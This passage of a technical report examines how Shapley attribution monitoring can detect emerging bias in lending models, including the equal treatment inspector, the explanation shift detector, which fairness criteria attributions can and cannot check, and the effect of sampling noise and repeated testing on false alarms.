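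The same reasoning applies to Mougan Navarro's comparison of interventional and conditional Shapley attributions, which gave an AUC of 0.7364 with both variants for a linear income model. For a linear model, both kinds of attribution are linear functions of the same inputs, so a linear inspector can usually extract the same information from either. The result therefore doesn't show that the variants would agree for a more flexible model, although Mougan Navarro takes it in the thesis as a sign that the choice of variant hardly matters for comparing distributions.

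For a nonlinear inspector, the analyst can compute Shapley values for the inspector itself. A software tutorial, nobias' *Equal Treatment Inspector*, does this to find the features that best distinguish two racial groups in census data. It also suggests checking the procedure by assigning groups at random. In an artificial dataset of 2,000 points, the inspector's AUC was 0.84 for the real groups and 0.5 for the random ones.

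Amri-Jouidel and colleagues offer a more direct test of each feature. They derive a formula for the sampling error of a feature's contribution to the gap between two groups' approval or error rates, so one can test each contribution without repeatedly resampling the data. The result can depend on the rule used to divide the credit, as their census example showed, so they apply five rules and take the majority result. This test covers only differences in rates, while the inspector can also detect differences in the spread of attributions.

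### Simulated data

Mougan and colleagues first tested the inspector in the simulation described earlier, in which one of three features is a proxy. The model uses the proxy in one version of the simulation and has no reason to use it in the other. Each person's group depended on whether a hidden variable was above or below zero. The researchers gradually increased the proxy's correlation with this variable and trained separate inspectors on the attributions, the predictions and the raw inputs.

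They report the AUCs as curves, but one can calculate what a perfect model and inspector would give:

| Correlation with hidden variable | Raw inputs, both versions | Attributions, proxy used | Predictions, proxy used | Attributions or predictions, proxy not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The published curves follow this pattern. When the model used the proxy, the AUC for attributions rose steadily with the correlation. The AUC for predictions rose less because a prediction mixes the proxy with two features unrelated to the group. When the model did not use the proxy, only the inspector trained on raw inputs raised an alarm.

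A follow-up simulation tested whether the inspector's coefficients identify the right features. It included two proxies for the hidden variable, one half as correlated with it as the other. When the model used both, their coefficients grew with the correlation, and the stronger proxy's grew faster, while the coefficients of the unrelated features stayed at zero. All the features mattered equally to the outcome, so this test avoided the scaling problem described above.

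The researchers also repeated the main simulation with LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around each prediction. The results were similar but less stable, and LIME took much longer to run than SHAP.

### US census data

For a test on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict income from US census survey data, then compared racial groups in pairs. The lending-style model was XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and the inspectors were logistic regressions. The table shows average AUCs over 100 random samples. (Of the ten possible pairs, the results leave out Asian and white people.)

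| Groups compared | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| White and Other | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Other and Black | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Other and Mixed | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Asian and Black | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Asian and Mixed | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| White and Mixed | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| White and Black | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Black and Mixed | 0.60 | 0.52 |

In a separate test, randomly assigned groups gave an AUC of 0.501, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.494 to 0.507. Even for the Black and Mixed pair, the interval was 0.586 to 0.610, so chance can't explain the result for any pair.

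The attributions revealed more about group membership than the predictions did for every pair of groups, as expected, because a prediction is only the sum of its attributions. The difference was larger in some other tasks. A model that predicted whether people still lived at the same address as a year earlier gave Asian and Mixed people similar scores for different reasons, and the AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.75 from attributions but only 0.51 from predictions.

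An inspector that performs better than chance proves only that the groups' attributions have different distributions. This can happen even when a model applies the same formula to both groups, if their incomes differ. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis by one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim that such an inspector proves that the model treats the groups differently.

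To find the leading proxies, Mougan and colleagues compared the inspector's coefficients with those from randomly assigned groups. Education stood out most, and working hours mattered less. But in the check with a linear income model, which covered only white people and the Other group, education's coefficient was close to zero (−0.007). The largest were 0.58 for class of worker (such as private employee or self-employed) and 0.35 for marital status. Education's coefficient may have been small because the income model relied heavily on education, as the formula above would predict. Either way, the ranking of proxies depends on the model and the groups compared.

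### The explanation shift detector

The same technique can compare periods instead of groups. Mougan and colleagues call this version the explanation shift detector. They compute attributions for two sets of people, one held out from the original data and one from new data, and train a classifier to tell which set each list of attributions came from. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no shift. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's coefficients can help identify which features' attributions shifted. The method doesn't require true outcomes or group membership.

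For a fair comparison, the original data must be held out from the model's training. A flexible model may behave differently on the people in its training data than on anyone else, and the classifier could detect that difference even if nothing had changed over time.

Mougan Navarro tested the detector on data like those in the earlier example of a model that predicts the product of two features, and gradually increased the correlation between those features. Mougan Navarro then scored each method on how closely its output tracked the size of the change, with 1 meaning a perfect straight-line relationship. The explanation shift detector scored 0.99, a classifier trained on raw inputs scored 0.18, and a standard test of each input's distribution scored 0.01.

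The input classifier probably did poorly because it was a logistic regression, which can detect a change in averages but not a change in correlation. The correlation raises the average product of the two features, and their attributions contain that product, so a logistic regression can detect the change in the attributions. A more flexible classifier might have detected it in the inputs too. Comparing the distributions of predictions by Wasserstein distance, which requires no attributions, scored 0.97.

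### A group absent from the training data

In the experiment closest to emerging bias, Mougan Navarro trained income models without one racial group, then added members of that group to the new data in growing proportions. Race was not an input. The table shows how closely each method's output tracked the new group's share for two types of model.

| Method | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
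| Test of each input's distribution | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Explanation shift detector | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between prediction distributions (Wasserstein) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Test of the prediction distribution | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Classifier trained on inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier trained on predictions | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty of the model's predictions | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Ranking of features by attribution (NDCG) | 0.37 | 0.81 |

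The detector clearly outperformed NDCG, the ranking score that Amazon and Microsoft use. But the simple test of each input did just as well, and according to the thesis, the difference between the two is not statistically significant. In this experiment, the advantage of attributions over the simple test is therefore that they can link the change to the features the model uses, not that they detect it better.

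These scores also measure only how steadily a method's output rises, not by how much. In a related experiment, Asian people were absent from the training data and made up half of the new data. The detector's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the model and classifier, which is a modest signal for such a large change in the population.

The signal is weak partly because the rest of the new data resembles the old. If a share $s$ of new applicants belongs to a group whose attributions have shifted, and the classifier would have an AUC of $a$ for that group alone, its AUC for everyone is

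$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1-s}{2}+s\,a$$

In the lending example, the rise in group B's postcode risk gives an $a$ of 0.76. When group B makes up 10 percent of applicants, the overall AUC is only 0.53, and at 2 percent it is 0.505. A lender that knows applicants' groups should therefore run the detector on each group separately.

### Combining the two into a monitor

Neither the inspector, which compares groups, nor the explanation shift detector, which compares periods, makes both comparisons. To monitor emerging bias, a lender can compute the inspector's AUC at release and again in each later window, such as every month, and test whether it has changed.

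Testing each month's AUC against 0.5 would not work well. In the census data, every pair of groups had an AUC of at least 0.60 to begin with, so the alarm would go off on the first day and never stop. The lender can instead test the change since release:

$$z=\frac{\text{AUC}_t-\text{AUC}_0}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_t^2+\text{SE}_0^2}}$$

SE is the standard error of each AUC, and the formula assumes that the two samples contain different people. The published confidence interval for white and Black people implies a standard error of about 0.004. With two samples of that size, a change in AUC of about 0.011 would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

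The lender also has to decide whether to keep the original inspector or train a new one in each window. The original provides a constant standard, but it can miss a proxy that emerges later. A new inspector can find that proxy, but its AUC also varies with its training data, which the formula above does not account for. Each new inspector should at least train on the same number of people from each group.

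The next table compares the two options in the lending example, this time with a mean postcode risk of 1 in group B at release. It also shows the AUC of the explanation shift detector within each group, comparing current applicants with those at release. (The figures assume large samples and independent, normally distributed features.)

| Change since release | Group AUC, original inspector | Group AUC, new inspector | Detector AUC, group A | Detector AUC, group B |
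|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group B's postcode risk rises from 1 to 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Group B's postcode risk falls from 1 to −1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Group B's income falls by 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Everyone's income falls by 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When group B's postcode risk falls to −1, postcode starts to raise the group's scores instead of lowering them. A new inspector has the same AUC as before, because postcode still separates the groups equally well, but the original inspector's AUC drops to 0.24, which reveals the reversal. When group B's income falls, only the new inspector detects the change, because income did not distinguish the groups at release, so running both inspectors makes it possible to detect both changes.

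The detector then shows which group moved. In the last row, it raises an alarm in both groups, but the group AUC stays the same because everyone's income fell equally. The alarms are a reason to check the model's accuracy, but not evidence that the difference between groups is widening.

A change in the mix of groups can shift charts of overall averages but does not affect the group AUC, because each comparison involves one person from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. A change of model can affect the AUC, though. Mougan and colleagues found lower AUCs for very simple decision trees than for more complex models, probably because a simple tree uses few features. If the lender replaces its model, it should recompute the AUC at release by running the new model on the stored applications.

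### Evidence over time

Only one set of these experiments compares real data from different years. Mougan Navarro trained models on 2014 census data from California and applied the explanation shift detector to 2018 data from each US state and Puerto Rico. For income, California in 2018 was the hardest to distinguish from California in 2014, and Puerto Rico was the easiest, mainly because of people's place of birth. The differences between places were larger than the change within California over four years.

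This experiment covers two dates but does not compare racial groups, so it does not test whether any gap between them widened. The census comparison of racial groups uses a single year, and the test by Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also compares men and women at one moment. In the simulations and the experiment with the absent group, the researchers created the changes themselves by altering a correlation or the mix of people.

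None of these experiments tracks the group AUC of a deployed model from one window to the next. Researchers could do this with the ten years of surgical data that Davis and colleagues analysed, and check whether the AUC changed before the gaps in accuracy did.

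## Which fairness criteria attribution monitoring can check

An attribution monitor has access only to the model, the applications, the background sample and, if the lender records it, each applicant's group. It can check a fairness criterion only if these inputs are enough to determine whether the model meets it. They are enough for some criteria, but others depend on how applicants would have repaid or on what caused their circumstances.

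### Not using the protected feature

One possible criterion is that the model should not use a protected feature, such as sex. If the software computes attributions exactly, any nonzero interventional attribution to sex proves that the model uses sex directly, but a nonzero conditional attribution does not.

An attribution of zero is weaker evidence, because the model might still use sex for applicants unlike those in the sample. A more direct check is to change only the recorded sex on each application and score it again. But neither method detects proxies for sex. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which other researchers altered models to shrink the attribution of a sensitive feature, but the models remained unfair.

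### Demographic parity

Average attributions recover a gap in average scores exactly, by the group-gap identity, but they don't recover a gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score above 0, everyone in group A scores 0.1, and everyone in group B scores −0.3. The gap in average scores is 0.4, and the lender approves all of group A and none of group B. If everyone in group A scored 1.4 and everyone in group B scored 1.0, the gap would still be 0.4, but the lender would approve everyone.

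A lender that stores each applicant's attributions, not just the averages, can add them up to recover every score, then apply the cut-off to get the exact approval rates. But the lender already had the scores, so the attributions add nothing to the check. Shapley values help only to explain the result, as when Amri-Jouidel and colleagues split a gap in approval rates among the features.

### Equal treatment implies demographic parity

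Equal treatment, in the sense of Mougan and colleagues, requires the attributions to have the same distribution in both groups. It is a stricter criterion than demographic parity. To prove this, let $B$ be any set of scores, such as all those above the cut-off, and let $C$ be the set of attribution lists that produce a score in $B$:

$$C=\Bigl\{\phi:\ \phi_0+\sum_j\phi_j\in B\Bigr\}$$

By efficiency, an applicant's score is in $B$ exactly when the applicant's attributions are in $C$. Under equal treatment, the attributions are equally likely to be in $C$ in either group, so

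$$P(f(X)\in B\mid G=a)=P(\phi\in C\mid G=a)=P(\phi\in C\mid G=b)=P(f(X)\in B\mid G=b)$$

Since this is true for every $B$, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and approval rates are equal at every cut-off.

The proof requires a single model and background sample for both groups. It also requires the attributions of all features, but the Equal Treatment Inspector, the classifier that tests for equal treatment, leaves out the protected feature's attribution. For example, suppose a linear model deducts 10 points for being a woman, and its other inputs have the same distribution for both sexes. The remaining attributions then contain no information about sex, so the inspector's AUC is 0.5 even though women score 10 points less. A lender whose model uses the protected feature has to check that attribution separately.

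Demographic parity does not imply equal treatment, because differences between groups can cancel when the attributions are added up. Mougan and colleagues show this with the model $f=x_1+x_2$. Each person has a low number, drawn evenly from the range −3 to −1, and a high number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In group A, $x_1$ is the high number and $x_2$ the low one. In group B, it is the other way round. Everyone's score is the sum of one low and one high number, so the scores have the same distribution in both groups. If half the background sample comes from each group, both features have a mean of 0, and the average attributions are:

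| Group | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Either attribution alone almost always reveals a person's group, while the score reveals nothing about it. (Mougan and colleagues subtract each group's own mean, so in their version the attributions average zero in both groups and differ only in the shape of their distributions. With one fixed background sample, which monitoring requires, the difference is much larger.)

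Such cancellation also occurs in trained models. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure it with a cancellation ratio. For two groups, one can write it as

$$1-\frac{|\text{gap in average score}|}{\sum_j|\text{gap in average attribution of feature }j|}$$

The ratio is 0 if all the attribution gaps point the same way and 1 if they cancel completely, as in the example above. Özbulak and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise malignant skin lesions and glaucoma, with a penalty for unequal treatment of patients who had the same diagnosis. Among these patients, the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83, so the score gaps were less than two fifths of the total size of the attribution gaps. But the attributions were for the networks' internal dimensions, not for named inputs such as age. With many dimensions, random differences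 would also partly cancel, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a network penalises a group in one way and compensates it in another.

### Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration

Attributions cannot show whether a model meets any of the three criteria that involve true outcomes. Suppose two worlds have the same model and the same applications, and therefore the same attributions. In each world, group B has 100 applicants. The lender approves the 50 that the model scores at 0.8 and refuses the 50 that it scores at 0.2. The worlds differ only in how many of these applicants would repay.

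| Group B | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 40 of 50 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 10 of 50 (20%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Would repay, of those who score 0.8 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Would repay, of those who score 0.2 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

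Suppose group A sends in the same mix of applications as group B, and its members repay in both worlds the way group B's members do in world 1. The model then satisfies demographic parity and equal treatment in both worlds. It also satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration in world 1, but violates all three in world 2. Any statistic the lender computes from the applications, scores and attributions is the same in both worlds, so a monitor that correctly raised an alarm in world 2 would raise a false alarm in world 1.

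Waiting for repayments helps the lender check only calibration at the higher score. The lender learns whether 40 or 36 of the approved applicants repaid, but it does not learn whether 10 or 24 of the people it refused would have repaid.

A lender can estimate current error rates without new outcomes by assuming that each kind of applicant still repays at the same rate as at release, provided it has data from that time on applicants like those it now refuses. But this assumption rules out concept drift. The estimate also requires only the applications and the old outcomes, not attributions. Mougan Navarro likewise concludes that nobody can accurately estimate a model's performance on new, unlabelled data without extra assumptions.

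The thesis illustrates the difference between equal treatment and equal errors with a model that grants every loan. The model satisfies equal treatment because all its attributions are zero. Mougan Navarro argues that its errors would still differ between men and women if they repaid at different rates. This is true of the share of approved applicants who default, but not of the true- and false-positive rates, which are both 100 percent in every group, so the model satisfies equalized odds. The thesis compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which is undefined here because approving everyone produces no false negatives.

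Once true outcomes are available, attributions can help to explain a gap. Özbulak and colleagues apply the same addition as in the group-gap identity to people with the same outcome $y$. For two groups, this gives

$$E[f\mid a,y]-E[f\mid b,y]=\sum_j\bigl(E[\phi_j\mid a,y]-E[\phi_j\mid b,y]\bigr)$$

In the experiments, a training penalty on the attribution gaps reduced the gap in equalized odds by 9 to 39 percent, while balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. These results are attainable, but a developer should not expect them, because the settings were selected on the test data.

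*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) takes a different approach, but it also needs true outcomes. It explains each person's prediction once for every group, using as the baseline a typical member of that group with the same outcome, and checks whether the explanations differ. In a linear model, if $m_{aj}$ and $m_{bj}$ are the two baseline values of feature $j$, the difference between the unscaled attributions is

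$$\beta_j(x_j-m_{aj})-\beta_j(x_j-m_{bj})=\beta_j(m_{bj}-m_{aj})$$

The person's own value $x_j$ drops out, so the comparison measures differences between the groups' typical members, not how the model handles that person.

### Counterfactual and path-based fairness

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Changing only the group entry in a person's record doesn't test this, because other entries might have been different too. For example, *Fairness Invariants* (2026) notes that changing a person's sex from male to female in census data also means changing "husband" to "wife".

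It is much harder to say what someone's income or postcode would have been. That requires a structural causal model, which has three parts, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explain:

- a graph of which variables affect which others
- equations that determine each variable from its causes
- a probability distribution for the factors that nobody observed

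The same score can be fair under one causal model and unfair under another. Suppose an applicant from group B has a postcode risk of 1.2, which lowers the score by 0.48 in the earlier lending model. If belonging to group B raises a person's postcode risk by 1, for instance because landlords discriminate, the applicant would have had a postcode risk of 0.2 and a score 0.40 higher as a member of group A. If group membership has no effect on postcode, and the two are related only because both depend on where a person's family came from, the applicant would have had the same postcode and score in either group. The postcode attribution is −0.48 in both cases, and both causal models can fit the same data.

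Path-specific fairness allows group membership to affect the score through some causal routes but not others. For example, a lender might accept an effect through income but not one through postcode. Applying this criterion requires a causal model and a decision about which routes are acceptable. Attributions do not correspond to these routes. If living in a poor area makes it harder to find well-paid work, postcode affects the score partly through income, and the interventional variant attributes that part of the effect to income.

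An audit can avoid building a causal model by replacing some of the inputs directly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets a candidate's protected proxies to the values of a privileged baseline, scores the candidate again and records the change. This shows how the model responds to those inputs, but not how the candidate's education or work history would have differed under the baseline values.

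### The dispute over equal treatment

Mougan and colleagues base their criterion on a liberal tradition in political philosophy, represented by Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick, which holds that people deserve the same treatment whatever their protected characteristics, even if the outcomes differ. Mougan and colleagues argue that demographic parity is a poor measure of this ideal because outcomes can be equal even when treatment differs.

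Even when groups have equal outcomes, there are good practical reasons to check how the model produced them. In Lundberg's loan simulation, two errors cancelled out on average but still left some women with worse scores than they should have had.

However, a model can apply the same rule to two groups and still produce different attributions for them. In the example $f=x_1+x_2$, one more unit of $x_1$ adds one point to anyone's score, and the attributions differ only because the groups have different inputs. More generally, a fixed model that doesn't use the protected feature gives the same attributions to identical applications, whatever group the applicants belong to.

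In a linear model, this makes equal treatment a condition on the applicants' features. The attribution of feature $j$ is $\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, so if $\beta_j$ is nonzero, we can calculate the feature's value from its attribution. The attributions therefore have the same distribution in both groups exactly when the features the model uses do.

The same problem arises in an example that Mougan and colleagues use to support their criterion, the blind review of scientific papers. They compare papers from Germany and the United Kingdom, and argue that reviewers should judge quality without regard to country. Suppose the reviewers don't know where any paper comes from and score them all by one rule, but the German papers happen to be more rigorous. The attributions for rigour would then differ by country, so the review would fail the test even though it was blind.

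*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore goes too far in claiming that an inspector's success proves different treatment.

Mougan Navarro has a possible answer to this objection, writing in the thesis that it is fair to hire someone for better grades, but unfair if those grades depend on ethnicity. On this view, differences between groups' inputs can be part of the injustice, so the test is right to flag them. This position is coherent, but it concerns how people came to have their grades as well as how the model uses them. Someone who thinks employers may reward good grades even if they depend on ethnicity will consider the same alarm a mistake.

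### Conditioning on accepted factors

A compromise is to compare only people who are alike in the factors that everyone accepts as relevant. Let $R$ stand for those factors. The condition becomes

$$P(\phi\in C\mid R=r,\,G=a)=P(\phi\in C\mid R=r,\,G=b)$$

for every set $C$ of attribution lists and every value $r$ that occurs in both groups. Popoola and Sheppard propose a condition of this kind as the general definition of fair explanations. The same thesis that claims proof from the inspector also makes a case for conditioning. It notes that a model's output can correlate with gender merely because gender correlates with a relevant feature such as education. For rankings, it therefore tests whether any association with the protected feature remains after taking the relevant features into account.

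In the earlier example where group B's average score was 0.45 lower, the groups differed in income, repayment history and postcode risk. If the lender accepts income and repayment history, it compares applicants with the same values for both, and only postcode's 0.40 contribution to the gap remains (assuming postcode is unrelated to the other two features within each group). If the lender also accepts postcode, no difference remains. Applicants with the same values for every input have the same attributions, so any model that doesn't use the protected feature passes automatically.

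Wang and colleagues put the idea into practice by picking 50 people at random from each group, pairing each with the most similar person in the other group, and testing whether the two resulting sets of attributions have the same distribution. They count a model as unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or less. They tried this on nine datasets, with two kinds of model built for the purpose. Models trained only on features weakly correlated with the protected feature passed, and models that clearly favoured one group through the protected feature failed. These are extreme cases, so the results are weaker evidence of how the test handles models that discriminate only through features moderately correlated with the protected one.

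With conditioning, passing the test also no longer guarantees demographic parity, only equal rates of favourable predictions among people who are alike in the accepted factors. On Dutch census data, one of the models passed the conditioned test with a p-value of 1.0, although its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 14 percentage points.

Its main drawback is that someone has to choose those factors. Wang and colleagues measure similarity by the ordinary geometric distance between people's data, which also determines which differences count. Popoola and Sheppard exclude proxies from the relevant features, but income and education are often both relevant and proxies. The hiring audit described above treats age as a merit feature in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, along with prior offences and the degree of the charge, but as a protected characteristic in census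 data. The number of prior offences is also debatable as a merit feature, because a person's record depends partly on where the police make arrests.

Conditioning also requires much more data. Five accepted factors with four levels each form 1,024 combinations. If a lender has 10,000 applicants and 1,000 of them belong to group B, each combination has on average fewer than one member of group B. The lender then has to match people who are only roughly alike, and the remaining differences between them can produce a difference in attributions.

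### What attributions can show about each criterion

The table assumes that the lender has exact interventional attributions from one fixed model and knows each applicant's group.

| Criterion | What attributions can show | What else the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| No direct use of the protected feature | A nonzero attribution proves use; zeros don't rule out proxies | Nothing |
| Demographic parity of average scores | The exact gap and each feature's contribution | Nothing |
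| Demographic parity of decisions | Average attributions don't determine the gap | Individual scores and the cut-off |
| Equal treatment | Evidence of a violation; a failed search doesn't prove that there is none | Nothing |
| Equal treatment given accepted factors | Evidence of a violation among similar people | An agreed list of factors and enough similar people in both groups |
| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | Nothing on their own | True outcomes, including those of refused applicants |
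| Calibration | Nothing on its own | True outcomes at every score to be checked |
| Counterfactual fairness | Nothing on its own | A structural causal model |
| Path-specific fairness | Nothing on its own | A structural causal model and a decision about which routes are acceptable |

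## Noise, error and false alarms in attribution monitoring

Even when attributions can in principle be used to check a fairness criterion, a lender sees only the people who happen to apply each week, and its software usually estimates their attributions instead of computing them exactly. Average attributions therefore fluctuate even if the model and the applicant population stay the same, and these fluctuations can hide a real change.

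### Small groups

In the lending model, the income attribution has a standard deviation of 0.5. If $n$ members of a group apply in a week, and $s$ is the standard deviation of a feature's attributions among them, the weekly average has a 95 percent margin of error of

$$1.96\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 200 group members a week, the margin of error is 0.07. If the group's average income attribution was 0 at release and is −0.05 this week, the drop could easily be due to chance.

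The lender can pool several weeks of data to check whether a small drop is real. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 0.05 at the 5 percent level, it needs about 785 people from the group. Detecting a drop of 0.20 with the same probability takes about 49.

| Group members per week | Weekly margin | Time to detect a drop of 0.05 | Time to detect a drop of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | Under a week | Under a week |
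| 200 | 0.07 | 4 weeks | Under a week |
| 20 | 0.22 | 39 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

These figures assume that the drop happens all at once and that the lender knows the exact average at release. In the smallest group, a drop of 0.05 takes nine months to detect. By then, the lender may already have some of the repayment outcomes that the monitor was supposed to anticipate.

The formula also assumes that applicants are independent. If people applied in clusters of five with identical attributions, for instance because an employer sent its staff to the lender, 200 applicants would provide only as much information as 40, and the margin would be 0.15. A lender can estimate a more realistic margin from how much its weekly averages varied during a period when it believes nothing changed.

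Mistakes in the group records make real changes look smaller. If a fifth of the people recorded as group B actually belong to group A, a drop of 0.40 in group B's average appears as a drop of 0.32, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many people.

### Repeated testing

A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A lender that tests 20 features every week runs 1,040 tests a year and can expect about 52 false alarms.

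The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Dividing by 20 limits the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5 percent. Dividing by 1,040 does the same for the whole year. The price is a wider margin:

| Level for each test | Expected false alarms a year | Margin with 200 members a week | Margin with 20 members a week |
|---|---|---|---|
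| 5% | 52 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.25% | 2.6 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 0.005% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

Holm's correction gives the same protection and detects at least as many real shifts. The lender sorts the 20 p-values, compares the smallest with 5 percent divided by 20, the next with 5 percent divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses this correction because it doesn't require independent tests. The lender's tests aren't independent either, since they concern the same applicants and reference window. Summing the attributions of related features before testing also helps because it leaves fewer tests.

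Large groups have the opposite problem. With 20,000 members a week, the margin is only 0.007, so the lender will find statistically significant shifts that hardly affect anyone. In the lending model, a drop of 0.007 in group B's average score lowers the group's approval rate by less than half a percentage point, while a drop of 0.05 lowers it from 50 to about 47 percent. The alarm should therefore go off only when a shift is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

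### Checking continuously

A lender might keep a running average of everyone since release and test it every week, instead of testing each week separately. This also produces too many false alarms. After 52 weekly tests at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32 percent, and it keeps rising as testing continues.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the lender knows the median postcode attribution in group B at release. The lender starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever a new applicant from the group has an attribution below that median, and by 0.5 whenever the attribution is above it.

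If nothing has changed, both results are equally likely, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the game is fair. The chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The lender can therefore check the stake after every applicant and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, without exceeding a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

When group B's mean postcode attribution drops by 0.40, which is one standard deviation, 84 percent of its members fall below the old median. The stake then reaches 20 after about 14 applicants on average. Detecting a smaller shift takes smaller bets and more applicants. For a drop of 0.05 in the income attribution, the best bet is about 8 percent of the stake, and the alarm goes off after about 950 applicants, compared with 785 for a single test planned in advance.

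This test reacts slowly after a long quiet period, because a win and a loss together cut the stake by a quarter. To avoid this, the lender can start a new bet every month while keeping the old ones running. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 240 keeps the chance of any false alarm from a year's 12 bets at or below 5 percent. A bet that starts just as the postcode shift happens then needs about 25 applicants to reach that level.

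### Noise from the computation

Some attribution software gives slightly different results each time it runs. Patel measured this variation for KernelSHAP and LIME, using one fixed model of census incomes and 120 people. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that works with any model by sampling subsets of features. Rerunning it typically changed a person's age attribution by 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points of predicted probability. As a share of all the attributions for a person, LIME's variation was about five times as large as KernelSHAP's.

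Noise this small hardly matters for a monitor, especially since averaging over a group shrinks it further. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) likewise found that SHAP's results were almost identical between runs on two of its datasets.

The variation can be much larger if each run draws a new background sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that confidently turns down a credit applicant. With one background sample of 100 people, the three most important features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. With another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

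A larger background sample reduces this variation. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a neural network's predictions of death for 13,476 intensive-care admissions, using 100 different background samples of each size. The variance of the age attribution fell by 86 percent when the sample grew from 100 to 500 people, and by 93 percent when it grew to 1,000.

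Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink when more people apply, because everyone's attributions use the same background sample. In a linear model, if the sample's mean for feature $j$ is too high by $e$, every applicant's attribution is too low by $\beta_j e$. In the lending model, a lender that drew 100 new background people each month would see the average income attribution differ between two months by up to about 0.14 through chance alone. The error would be the same for both groups, so it would cancel out of the gap between them. (In a model with interactions, it might not cancel completely.)

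Keeping the background sample fixed removes these false alarms, but a small fixed sample can still distort the results. One way to keep it small is to summarise the training data with a few typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the results more stable between runs, but that these results could differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

Computing attributions can take so long that a lender might calculate them for only some of its applicants, which increases the sampling error. In one experiment by Hwang and colleagues, explaining predictions for 9,000 people with ten features and 100 background cases took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. *φ-Table* (2025) found that samples of 50 to 300 people already gave stable feature rankings, but a ranking is much easier to estimate than a small change in one group's average attribution.

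Retraining also adds noise. Hwang and colleagues found that on smaller datasets, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed generally changed explanations more than drawing a new background sample did. Before blaming new data for an attribution shift, a lender could train several versions of the model on the old data and see how much their attributions differ.

A retrained model can also have very different attributions while remaining about as biased as before. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, compared a census income model with a retrained version that no longer used sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the gap in predictions between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The new model relied more on marital status and family relationship, and the two models made the same prediction for more than 98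 percent of people.

### Changes in how a feature is recorded

A change in data format can shift attributions even when it hardly affects decisions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) showed that common choices, such as whether to group ages into bands or how to encode race, can change a feature's apparent importance.

Patel tested the fixed census model with each person's age replaced by the midpoint of an age band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of people. For 45 to 94 percent, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same but the age attribution changed more than it normally would between runs of the software.

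These changes have a real cause, because the model receives different numbers. With three bands of equal width, it treats everyone under 41 as 29 years old. Averaging would cancel some of the changes, since 20-year-olds appear older and 40-year-olds younger. It would cancel less in a group of people mostly in their late thirties, so a new database format alone might trigger an alarm for that group.

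The three most important features typically stayed the same in Patel's test, so a ranking score such as NDCG would probably not detect the new format.

### Disagreement between methods

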